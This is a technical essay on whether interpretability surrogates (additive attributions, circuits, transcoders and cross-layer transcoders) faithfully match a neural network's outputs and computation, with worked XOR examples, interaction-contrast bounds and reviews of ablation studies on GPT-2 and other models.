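Requiring agreement on every input rules out a surrogate like the one that never flags a payment, which is usually right but always wrong about one rare kind of payment. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts the usual empirical fidelity with the requirement that surrogate and model give equal outputs for every input in the domain of interest. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) allow a tolerance, requiring a circuit's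 output to stay within a distance δ of the network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a set of test images. They chose this definition because a circuit that matches a network at any finite set of points can stop matching after a tiny change to the input.

Whether a surrogate is faithful then depends on the choice of domain. *How far can observation take us*, a blog post about a very small network, argues that there is always a larger domain to check. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several of its subcircuits (parts of the network run on their own) gave the right answer on all four possible inputs, and tests with noisy or stretched inputs did not narrow them down to one.

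### Agreement about changes

To compare how the network and the surrogate respond to a change in input, a researcher records how much each one's output changes. If every changed input stays inside the domain, exact agreement on that domain already guarantees that both outputs change by the same amount.

Approximate agreement guarantees much less. If each output of the surrogate can be off by δ, the difference between two outputs can be off by 2δ. A surrogate that is always within 0.05 of the network can therefore get the direction wrong for any change whose true effect is smaller than 0.1. Removing one word from a long passage often has a small effect, so a surrogate could predict the network's answers well and still be useless for finding which words matter. Removing words can also produce text that nobody would write, which is outside the domain.

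Researchers can change components as well as inputs. Hadad and colleagues' second definition requires the circuit's output to stay within δ of the network's when the switched-off components take any values they could take for inputs in a region. In *Poking and editing the circuits*, the sequel to the XOR post, overwriting neurons separated, by a small margin, two subcircuits that had tied on input-output tests. Setting neurons outside the subcircuits to extreme values made both fail.

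The choice of how to change the input can even reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose a spam filter adds 0.6 to a message's score if it contains "prize", "winner" or both, and 0.4 if it contains a link. For a message with all three, "prize" matters most according to one explanation and the link matters most according to another. A sufficiency test keeps only the named item and measures how much of the score remains. "Prize" does better on this test, keeping 0.6 against 0.4 for the link. A comprehensiveness test deletes the named item and measures how far the score falls. Here the link does better, because deleting it lowers the score by 0.4, while deleting "prize" has no effect as long as "winner" remains.

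In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two tests, and a third based on predicting changes in the score, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They conclude that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which test to use, and that researchers have to justify a test by what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. One of their cases is the notice listing the principal reasons for a refusal, which US lenders must send when they refuse credit.

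### The same steps

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates mechanistic faithfulness with sorting algorithms. Many procedures can sort a list, and someone who sees only the sorted lists cannot tell which procedure produced them. Hadad and colleagues give a smaller example, a toy circuit that combines six components by XOR and always outputs its second input, x₂. One component on its own copies x₂. Two other components together compute x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂), which equals x₂ because x₁ cancels. Both subcircuits give the same output as the full circuit on every input, but only the pair uses x₁.

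Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose checking an explanation's steps by comparing intermediate values. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the network's activations over some distribution of data. Olah suggests that if two sorting algorithms had to match in memory after every operation, they would probably have to be the same algorithm.

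The result of this test also depends on the inputs chosen. The bank's third surrogate fails it on payments with exactly one warning sign, but all its intermediate values match on a sample where every payment has both signs or neither. Olah also warns that a transcoder, though it replaces only one step at a time, can imitate a layer's output by a mechanism the layer does not use.

Whether a surrogate follows the "same steps" as the network also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that two systems can behave identically and have the same parts, connected in the same way, yet carry out each step differently. The bank's network could count warning signs by adding numbers or by looking up the total in a table. Whether that difference matters depends on why someone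 is asking. A surrogate that copied every detail would be as hard to understand as the network.

### Fidelity and accuracy

None of the four claims is about whether the network is right. If the network misses a fraud, a faithful surrogate must miss it too. A surrogate that caught the fraud would be more accurate but less faithful.

*Faithful to What?* shows that a surrogate can be faithful to a network but much less accurate than the network itself. Its linear surrogate closely matched a network that predicts insurance costs, but scored only 0.67 against the true costs. The network scored 0.87, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78.

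A test on California house prices used a network trained on the middle 80% of the income range. Its linear surrogate matched it about equally well in that range and in the top 10% of incomes, with a score near 0.65 in both. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately in the top 10%, because the network's predictions were much worse there.

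Two models can also agree simply because both are accurate. If each answers 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, they must give the same answer to at least 90% of them, however differently they work. A high agreement score may therefore show only that both models are good at the task.

### Language models as surrogates for one another

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, provides the fullest measurement of the gap between agreeing on answers and agreeing about changes. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of most widely used language models, so they study open models and hope that the findings carry over. The surrogates in this paper are therefore other language models, which are not simple and were not trained to imitate their targets.

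The team compared eleven models from four families. One test, BoolQ, has 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. For each question, the team computed each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to the probability of "false". Prediction agreement is the squared correlation of two models' log-odds across questions. It runs from 0 to 1 and is not the percentage of matching answers. The team then removed one segment of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in log-odds, which they call the segment's attribution. Attribution agreement is the squared correlation of two models' attributions.

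Median prediction agreement was 0.719 with single words removed and 0.718 with whole sentences removed, while median attribution agreement was 0.168 and 0.451. Across seven test settings and 55 pairs of models, prediction agreement was higher than attribution agreement in 360 of 385 comparisons. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the gap at sentence level, since even the noisiest pair could have reached about 0.91. It doesn't explain the low word-level attribution agreement either, which was just as low among open models that give identical results every time.

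This is weaker evidence than it seems that models can agree on answers and disagree about what drives them, because the comparison favors prediction agreement. Both models tend to assign high log-odds to questions whose correct answer is "true" and low log-odds to "false" questions, so pooling the two groups produces a high correlation even if the models agree on little else. Attributions are differences between two log-odds for the same question, so most of this shared offset cancels. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the sentence-level comparison with the correct answer held fixed.

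| BoolQ questions compared | Prediction agreement | Attribution agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly closes within each answer, and it reverses when the comparison also keeps only cases where both models are right. The reversal needs some caution too, because keeping only correct answers restricts the log-odds to one side of zero, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. The team presents it as a diagnostic alongside the pooled results.

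The word-level gap is probably more robust. Prediction agreement does not depend on what the researchers remove, so the word-level figure of 0.168 would have to rise a good deal to match the 0.4 to 0.5 found within a single answer. The gap would nearly disappear, though, if 0.168 were compared with the figures of about 0.2 for questions that both models got right.

Other kinds of change also gave low agreement. On 400 items from a harder test of reasoning about text, the two GPT models' predictions agreed at 0.84 under a set of reworded instructions, but the shifts in log-odds that the rewording caused agreed at only 0.095.

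Similar internals did not guarantee similar attributions. Among the open models, average attention patterns over the BoolQ prompt agreed at 0.904, yet one model's attention explained only about 0.002 of the variation in another model's attributions. This is partly because attention is never negative, while removing a sentence can push an answer either way. Attention explained about 0.20 of the variation in the size of the effects. Chlenski and colleagues call such comparisons of internals "mechanistic fidelity", but two models can have similar attention patterns without computing their answers by the same steps.

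A surrogate can still be useful on some inputs. The team used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o, and ranked the questions by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, against 47% for the rest. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o 63% of the time in the top third. The surrogate did worst when one of the closed models answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, with a match of only 40% to 49% even in the top third. Those may be the cases where an explanation is most valuable.

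These results show that average agreement is poor evidence that two models respond alike to a change in the input, at least a small one such as removing a word. They do not show how large the disagreement is for a linear model, decision tree or transcoder fitted to the network it stands in for.

### Is prediction on new inputs enough?

Researchers disagree about which of these claims an explanation needs to meet. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes surrogates that match a network's behaviour while hiding intermediate steps. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about the network's behaviour on new inputs, and asked for inputs on which the surrogate failed. Georg Lange, one of the researchers behind the work, replied that faithfulness is a stronger claim. Two models could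 both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but an account of how one works would be false of the other.

The case for requiring only that a surrogate predict the network's outputs is partly practical. A bank that wants to know which payments its network will flag doesn't need the surrogate to follow the same steps, as long as it gets every answer right. People can also check outputs, whereas whether the steps match depends on how finely they are described. Physicists are in a similar position with Bohm's theory, which reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics from a very different account of what particles do. If a difference in mechanism matters in practice, it should change an output somewhere, so a critic can reasonably ask for an input on which the surrogate and the network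 disagree.

However, nobody can test a language model on every input, so knowing the steps it takes may be the best available evidence about how it behaves on untested inputs. Olah worries about unfaithful mechanisms partly because they may generalise differently outside the training distribution. To that extent, both sides want a surrogate that matches the model on untested inputs, but they disagree about whether to look for evidence of this in the outputs or in the mechanism.

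Lange's standard is stricter. He says a transcoder is meant to teach people how the original model solved the task, and that one with perfect outputs "always and everywhere" could still fail to do so. This also matters in practice because people edit and retrain networks. Suppose the bank lowers the threshold in the second component from 2 to 1. The network now flags every payment with a single warning sign. The same edit to the third surrogate changes nothing, because its first component never takes the value 1. Anyone using the surrogate to predict the effect of the edit would have been wrong, even though the two systems had agreed on every possible input.

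The reader's standard is enough for someone who will use the network as it is and can test the surrogate on the inputs that matter. Someone who plans to modify the network, or who wants to know whether it computes an answer or has memorised it, also needs the surrogate to follow the same steps as the network. Bell's theorem concerns only outputs, so a counterpart for networks could not detect a surrogate that gets every output right by the wrong steps.

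## Surrogates whose form guarantees a mismatch

Additive surrogates have their own, simpler version of the CHSH quantity S, with a limit that a network can break. Anyone who can run a network on four inputs can calculate this quantity.

### The interaction contrast

Take two features of an input that can each be 0 or 1, and hold all the others fixed. An additive surrogate then has the form

g(x₁, x₂) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂),

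where c includes the contributions of the fixed features. Its interaction contrast is

g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0).

In this sum, g₁(1), g₁(0), g₂(1) and g₂(0) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, as do the four copies of c. The contrast of an additive surrogate is therefore zero for any g₁ and g₂. This means that changing x₁ changes the surrogate's output by the same amount at both values of x₂.

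A network doesn't have to obey this. Let C be the network's contrast, and let e = f − g be the surrogate's error on each input. Since g contributes nothing to the contrast,

C = e(1,1) − e(1,0) − e(0,1) + e(0,0).

If all four errors were smaller than |C|/4, the right-hand side could not reach C, so at least one error must be |C|/4 or more. The same step gave the CHSH error bound, except that a local model can account for part of the quantum value of S, while an additive surrogate accounts for none of C.

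The bound is also the best possible. A surrogate that is off by C/4 at (0,0) and (1,1) and by −C/4 at the other two inputs has zero contrast, and with two yes-or-no features, any surrogate with zero contrast is additive.

More training data cannot remove this error, because the proof covers every additive surrogate, however it was fitted. But a contrast of zero on one set of four inputs doesn't show that a network is additive. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives the example of a single unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit's contrast is 0 when x₁ and x₂ each take the values 0 and 1, but it is 2 when they each take the values −1 and 1, so every additive surrogate is wrong by at least 0.5 on at least one of the four inputs in the second set.

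The bound applies to the surrogate's final output. The bank's network, which flags only payments that are both large and foreign, has a contrast of 1, yet a surrogate can match it exactly by giving one point for each property and flagging payments with two points. This is possible because the cutoff makes the surrogate's flag non-additive, even though its points are additive.

### XOR

Applying a cutoff to a sum of separate terms for x₁ and x₂ cannot reproduce XOR. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises XOR's output when x₂ is 0 and lowers it when x₂ is 1, but it moves the sum in the same direction in both cases. The contrast f(0,0) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) + f(1,1) is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for XOR and 0 for any additive function, so every additive surrogate has an error of at least 0.5 on at least one of the four inputs.

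| Input | XOR | Constant 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

If all four inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.5 whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same holds for x₂. The constant 0.5 matches all of these averages but is wrong by 0.5 on every input.

The surrogate x₁ + x₂ is more misleading because it matches the network perfectly at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). At (1,1), it gives 2 instead of 0. An additive surrogate can match any values at three of the four inputs, so a perfect match there is no evidence that the network is additive. The entire contrast then appears as error at the fourth input. An additive surrogate can also always fit the tests if one of the two features never changes, just as a local model always exists when one of Bell's experimenters never changes the setting.

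Some popular explanation methods have this form. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give each feature of an input a score, and that a baseline value plus the scores of the features present serves as a surrogate. SHAP sets each score to the feature's average effect over all orders of adding the features. For XOR at (1,1), with (0,0) as the baseline, adding x₁ first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so its score is 0. The score of x₂ is also 0. The surrogate is therefore right at (0,0) and (1,1) but wrong by 1 at the other two inputs, and the scores suggest that neither feature matters even though changing either one flips the output.

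Other restrictions on form produce different mismatches. *Faithful to What?* tested a linear surrogate on a network that had learned x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. The surrogate failed completely, with a score of about −0.01. An additive surrogate could have matched the network exactly, because there was only one feature. The corresponding contrast for linear surrogates is f(−4) − 2f(0) + f(4), which is zero for every linear function. It is about −6.05 for x·sin(x), so any linear surrogate has an error of at least a quarter of that, about 1.5, at one or more of the three points.

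### Average error

A bound on the worst of four errors gives little information about the average error, which fidelity scores usually measure. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) provides that information by splitting a function into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair of features and so on. Each term averages to zero over any one of its features. If the features are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output.

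Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use this to identify the best additive surrogate for independent features. It is the sum of the overall average and each feature's partial dependence curve, which shows the network's average output at each value of that feature. The variance it misses equals the variance of the interaction terms, and reweighting the curves cannot reduce it.

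With two independent features that are 0 or 1 equally often, the interaction term is C/4 or −C/4 on every input. For XOR, this term accounts for all of the variance. For OR, which is 1 when at least one feature is 1, the contrast C is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the best additive surrogate captures two thirds of the variance.

Fidelity can be much higher than this without any change in C. Suppose each input to OR is 1 a tenth of the time. The best additive surrogate then captures about 95% of the variance, which most researchers would be happy with. But at (1,1), which comes up once in a hundred inputs, it gives 1.81 instead of 1.

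Selbæk and Hammer's result fails when features depend on each other. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, XOR is always 0, and a surrogate that always gives 0 has perfect fidelity. In their tests on 13 real data sets, 48% of the results for methods other than partial dependence exceeded the supposed ceiling on additive surrogates. The bound of |C|/4 still holds in such cases, but it may concern combinations of features that never appear in the data. The resulting error matters only if those combinations could occur in use.

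### Removing one component or two

The same arithmetic applies inside a network if x₁ and x₂ stand for two components, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Suppose either component can produce some behaviour on its own, as in an OR gate. Removing either alone changes nothing, but removing both stops the behaviour. A researcher who adds the effects of the single removals predicts that the double removal will do nothing, and is wrong by |C| = 1.

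Researchers often look for circuits by removing one connection at a time and keeping those whose removal matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method finds every connection in an AND gate but not in an OR gate. Starting with everything corrupted and restoring one connection at a time finds every connection in an OR gate but not in an AND gate. The removal method tests the gate on (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1), while the restoration method tests it on (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), so covering all four cases requires both.

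Chen and colleagues applied the removal and restoration methods to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and classified connections that only restoration found as parts of OR gates. Removing one of these connections had little effect, but that partly follows from the classification, since the removal method had already missed them. The connections entering an OR gate came almost exclusively from components with the same function, which is more informative. Chen and colleagues also found a third kind of gate, in which effects add, and these gates contributed significantly more to the output than AND and OR gates did. An additive account of this network may therefore be incomplete but still capture much of what it does.

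The best-studied example of redundancy is the way GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, copy the correct name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between the network's raw scores for the correct and incorrect names. Removing all three heads lowered this margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 in the intact network. After this removal, the direct contribution of eight other heads, which earlier research had identified as backups, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

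Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring each component of an intact network, even by removing it alone, can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. The same problem arises when XOR is tested on only three inputs, because the value at (0,0) could be anything. They therefore measure each head's effect with and without the three main heads present, and look for heads whose effect grows when the main heads are removed. This measure ranked a true backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

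Backups are only one kind of interaction. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) divided the 144 heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the published circuit for this task and the 118 outside it. They replaced each head's activity with its activity on a prompt with different names and recorded how far the margin fell.

| Circuit heads | Other heads | Fall in margin |
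|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 |
| on | off | 1.44 |
| off | on | 4.75 |
| off | off | 3.68 |

Adding the two separate falls predicts a fall of 6.19 when everything is removed, but the actual fall is 3.68. The contrast is about 2.5, so an additive account of these two groups must be wrong by at least 0.6 in one of the four conditions. As with XOR, the effect of the other heads also changes sign. They help when the circuit is present and push the network towards the wrong name when it is absent.

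The term "backup" also covers some quite different behaviour. One supposed backup head hurt performance in the intact network and helped after the main heads were removed, as one might expect of a backup. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resembled the main heads had almost the same effect whether or not the main heads were present. These three heads add to the behaviour independently of the main heads.

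Others doubt that backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. The researchers varied the strength of these neurons' signal from normal through zero to fully reversed, rather than simply deleting it. If a backup switches on when the signal fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contributions changed in nearly straight lines. Of 81 downstream units, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those had been opposing the signal all along and opposed it less as it weakened.

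The researchers accept that their test points show a smooth response but that these points do not rule out a different smooth curve. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports a gradual response in a different model when ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text are removed one by one.

For an additive surrogate, though, the dispute makes no difference. If a unit's contribution depends on the strength of another signal, the contrast between them is not zero, whether the dependence is a straight line or a sudden switch. The dispute does affect how far someone can extrapolate, because a straight-line response lets a researcher predict the effect of a large intervention from that of a small one.

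Interactions do not always occur, either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the contrast between a component and the rest of the network is zero wherever their effects on the output add, and small when the two prompts being compared are very similar. They also checked 129 transformers that other researchers had compiled from hand-written programs to test interpretability methods, and found that every contrast was practically zero in 99 of them. A method that works well on those networks may therefore miss interactions in a trained language model.

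### Measuring interactions

Calculating C for one pair takes four runs of the network. Calculating it for every pair by removing words takes 5,051 runs for a 100-word input and about half a million for a 1,000-word input. These runs test each pair only with all the other words present, and C can change when some of those words are missing.

Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu's H-statistic, from 2008, extends the idea to features with any range of values. For each combination of values of two features, it takes the network's average output over the data and subtracts the two features' partial dependence curves, after the joint averages and both curves have been shifted to have a mean of zero. H² is the sum of the squared remainders divided by the sum of the squared joint averages. With equally common inputs, H² is 1 for XOR and 1/3 for OR. Calculating H² directly on N data points takes on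 the order of N² runs of the network per pair of features, and if the features depend on each other, many of those runs use combinations of values that never occur.

Explanation methods for language models avoid checking every combination of inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the words "never fails to impress". Masking "never" makes the model's verdict negative, because "fails" then stands alone. Additive methods give both words positive scores and miss that the effect of each depends on the other.

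SPEX writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of words. Masking one more word in a subset flips the sign of its term. The coefficient for a pair of words is C/4, averaged over all ways of masking the others. An input with 100 words has about 75 million five-word subsets alone, but SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, then decodes the large terms from the model's outputs. Such codes let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. SPEX can handle around 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier methods. Its fidelity on masked inputs was up to 20% better than that of additive methods.

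It still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to about a tenth by using a pattern in language models. When a combination of words has a large term, the smaller combinations inside it usually do too. The method fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. The paper also applies it to attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where interactions accounted for more of the behaviour in later layers. The method works poorly when a combination has a large term but the smaller ones inside it don't, as with XOR, which has a pair term and no single-feature terms.

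The detection method also affects how common interactions appear to be. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) reports that about 71% of the explanations in its benchmark contained interactions, but its method also found interactions in models that were additive by design.

### Adding the missing terms

A surrogate with interaction terms can avoid this mismatch. *Can I trust you more?* (2018) proposes adding such terms to LIME, where they allow a closer fit to the network near the chosen input. For XOR, one is enough, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is right on all four inputs. The coefficient of x₁x₂ is C. The mismatch therefore shows only that an additive form was wrong for this network, and no such bound applies to surrogates in general.

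The reply has limits. A surrogate with terms for single features and pairs, but not for triples, also has a contrast that is always zero. This contrast is a sum of eight outputs with alternating signs. The surrogate's largest error on those eight inputs is at least an eighth of the size of the network's contrast. If a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, its contrast is 4, so the largest error is again at least 0.5.

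Pair scores can miss this kind of interaction completely. When the third input is 0, the other two behave like XOR and C is −2. When the third input is 1, C is +2, so the average is zero. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) gives a similar example in which one family of pair scores is zero for every pair and another gives a quarter where the true strength is a half. For the odd-or-even rule on k inputs, every surrogate without a k-way term has an error of at least 0.5 on some input.

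Extra terms also make a surrogate harder to read. With 100 features there are 4,950 possible pair terms and 161,700 possible triple terms. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) deals with this by sorting the features into separate groups, giving each group a single score, and adding a penalty for every pair of features in the same group. A group of five features contains ten pairs and so adds ten units of penalty. The method forms such a group only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

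*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) considers models that are sums of small networks, each taking one feature. It extends them by letting a network take several features at once. The extended models are significantly more accurate, but their feature interactions determine how hard it is to compute explanations with guarantees.

Most of the possible terms are negligible in practice. In Butler and colleagues' tests on film reviews and captioned images, about 200 terms, a tiny fraction of all the combinations, were enough to preserve the surrogate's fidelity. But that is still 200 terms to explain the output for one review or image, and Butler and colleagues concede that people find interactions harder to interpret than scores for single features.

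## Surrogates that give the right outputs by a different computation

An additive surrogate cannot match a network with a nonzero interaction contrast, whatever data researchers fit it to. Transcoders and circuits are much more flexible, and some of them could follow the network's steps exactly. Training may still produce a transcoder that reaches the same outputs in another way, and a researcher may pick one circuit out of many that fit equally well. The clearest examples come from small networks that researchers wrote by hand or can search exhaustively.

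### A memorised data point

Olah starts with a layer that takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. Two units per number are enough, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns those two units for each number by default.

Olah then mixed in many copies of one input, p, which is 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra unit that responds to p as a whole and outputs p. The absolute-value function treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised p when the layer had not.

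The transcoder memorises p because it is trained with a penalty that keeps the number of active units low. The ordinary solution activates three units on p, whereas the memorised unit handles p by itself. The total reduction in the penalty grows with the number of copies of p and the strength of the penalty, which fits Olah's finding that the product of the two controls whether the unit forms. When p made up 5% of the data, the memorised unit had already appeared, and the ordinary units for the first three positions had shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

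The transcoder can give the correct outputs at p and wrong outputs nearby. Suppose, to simplify, that the memorised unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs, while the ordinary units stay off. At p all three outputs are 1, which is correct. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the correct outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but the unit gives 0.9 for all three. Random data rarely contains inputs so close to p, so these errors would barely affect the average error in a test.

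Olah's remedy is to compare the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input. For the absolute-value function at p, the part of the table for the first three positions has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. For the simplified memorised unit, all nine entries are 1, because each output depends on all three inputs. If the training loss includes the squared differences between the two tables, it adds a penalty for the memorised unit at p, even though the unit's outputs there are exactly right.

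Full tables take a lot of computation, since the table for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million entries for every data point. Olah instead multiplies both tables by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the right total on average. In the toy example this removed the memorised unit, although the ordinary units for the first three positions were still slightly off.

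Olah points out that a transcoder can get around a penalty on total activity by forming units with large weights and very negative biases. These units are barely active, so they add little to the penalty, but they contribute a lot to the Jacobian. A penalty closer to a plain count of active units helps considerably.

An exact match also may not be desirable. Researchers believe that language models represent more features than they have neurons, by spreading each feature over several neurons that also help represent other features. If a feature occupies ten neurons, activating it should produce one large component in the Jacobian and nine small ones that belong to other features. A transcoder that matched all ten would reproduce the nine unwanted components too. Olah presents the experiment as preliminary.

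### Transcoders in language models

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures how well the Jacobians match by treating each one as a long list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity of the two lists. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. For a transcoder on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, it was only about 0.3. Transcoder features that closely track a single neuron of the original layer accounted for essentially all of this similarity. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

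Those remaining features also tend to change when someone retrains the transcoder. Of about 256,000 features in one transcoder, only about 20,400 had a close match in a second trained from a different random start, and most of the matched features were again copies of single neurons. Given Olah's point about clutter, 0.3 should not be judged against a perfect 1, and the comparison covers only small changes to the input. Even so, a feature whose presence depends on the random seed is a poor candidate for a step in the network's computation.

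Nobody knows the correct features of an ordinary language model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a small language model on children's stories and allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. They then trained a transcoder on one of these MLPs. The transcoder had the same width and the same limit of 8, so it could have copied the MLP's weights.

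The transcoder's outputs were very close to the layer's, with a normalised squared error of 0.01, but its units did not closely match the layer's true neurons. Korznikov and colleagues compared the vector that each true neuron adds to the output with the nearest vector in the transcoder, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.709. For a single pair of vectors, that is an angle of about 45 degrees. About 3.5% of the neurons almost never fire, which is far too few to explain the gap. A sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the layer's output from that same output rather than from the input, did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and an average similarity of 0.465. Better prediction therefore went with better recovery of the true neurons here, but even a very good fit did not ensure that the units were the right ones.

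### A lookup table in place of two steps

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to depart from the network's computation, because its units can also write to the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each of the four inputs is −1 or +1. The researchers set the network's weights by hand.

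The first layer has four neurons. Two of them compare a with b, using ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1). The first is 1 when a is +1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 only in the reverse case, so together they detect whether a and b differ. The other two neurons do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which adds the four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Its value is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

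A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer unit. It was in effect a lookup table from inputs to answers, made up of eight first-layer units. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four detected cases where one of the XORs is false.

This transcoder would lead a reader to conclude that the second layer contributes no step of its own, but deleting that layer's neuron stops the real network from computing the answer. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, have units that write only to their own layer's output. They also matched all 16 inputs, and they included the second step.

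According to the researchers, the sparsity penalty pushes training towards such shortcuts. An active early unit can write to any number of later layers without raising the count of active units, whereas a faithful account needs new active units at each later step. Some penalties also depend on the size of what a unit writes, but they measure it as the length of a single vector that joins the unit's outputs to all layers. A unit that writes with strength 1 to each of 16 layers then adds √16 = 4 to the penalty, while 16 separate units, each writing to one layer with strength 1, would add 16.

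That argument does not fully explain the toy result. A transcoder that copied the network's five neurons would have had 1.25 active units per input on average, one in the first layer and a quarter in the second. The lookup table had about 2. Training therefore ended at the lookup table even though a faithful solution with fewer active units was available. The researchers suggested separately penalizing what a unit writes to each layer, but a reader who had tried a version of this penalty on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how activity was spread across the layers.

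### The test on other inputs

The reader who wanted to see inputs on which the surrogate fails suggested trying values other than −1 and +1. Lange called this an interesting idea. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and the abstract of the conference version does not mention one.

The outcome is less obvious than it might seem. Consider a surrogate for the second layer's neuron that adds up four units, each computed directly from the inputs:

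ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3).

This surrogate has one step where the network has two, but it gives the same output for all inputs between −1 and +1, not just at the 16 corners. Within that range, the neuron is active only if |a − b| + |c − d| exceeds 3, and its value is the amount above 3. Each of the four units covers one combination of the signs of a − b and c − d.

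| a, b, c, d | Network | One-step surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, −0.9, 0.9, −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two disagree only when an input is outside the range, as in the last row. The trained lookup table may well fail inside the range, because training never constrained it between the corners. But a one-step surrogate does not have to fail there, so it could pass the suggested test even though it skips a step.

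### Indirect evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

No one knows the true computations of full-size language models, so the researchers could only look for signs of the same shortcut in them. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small with otherwise matched settings. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

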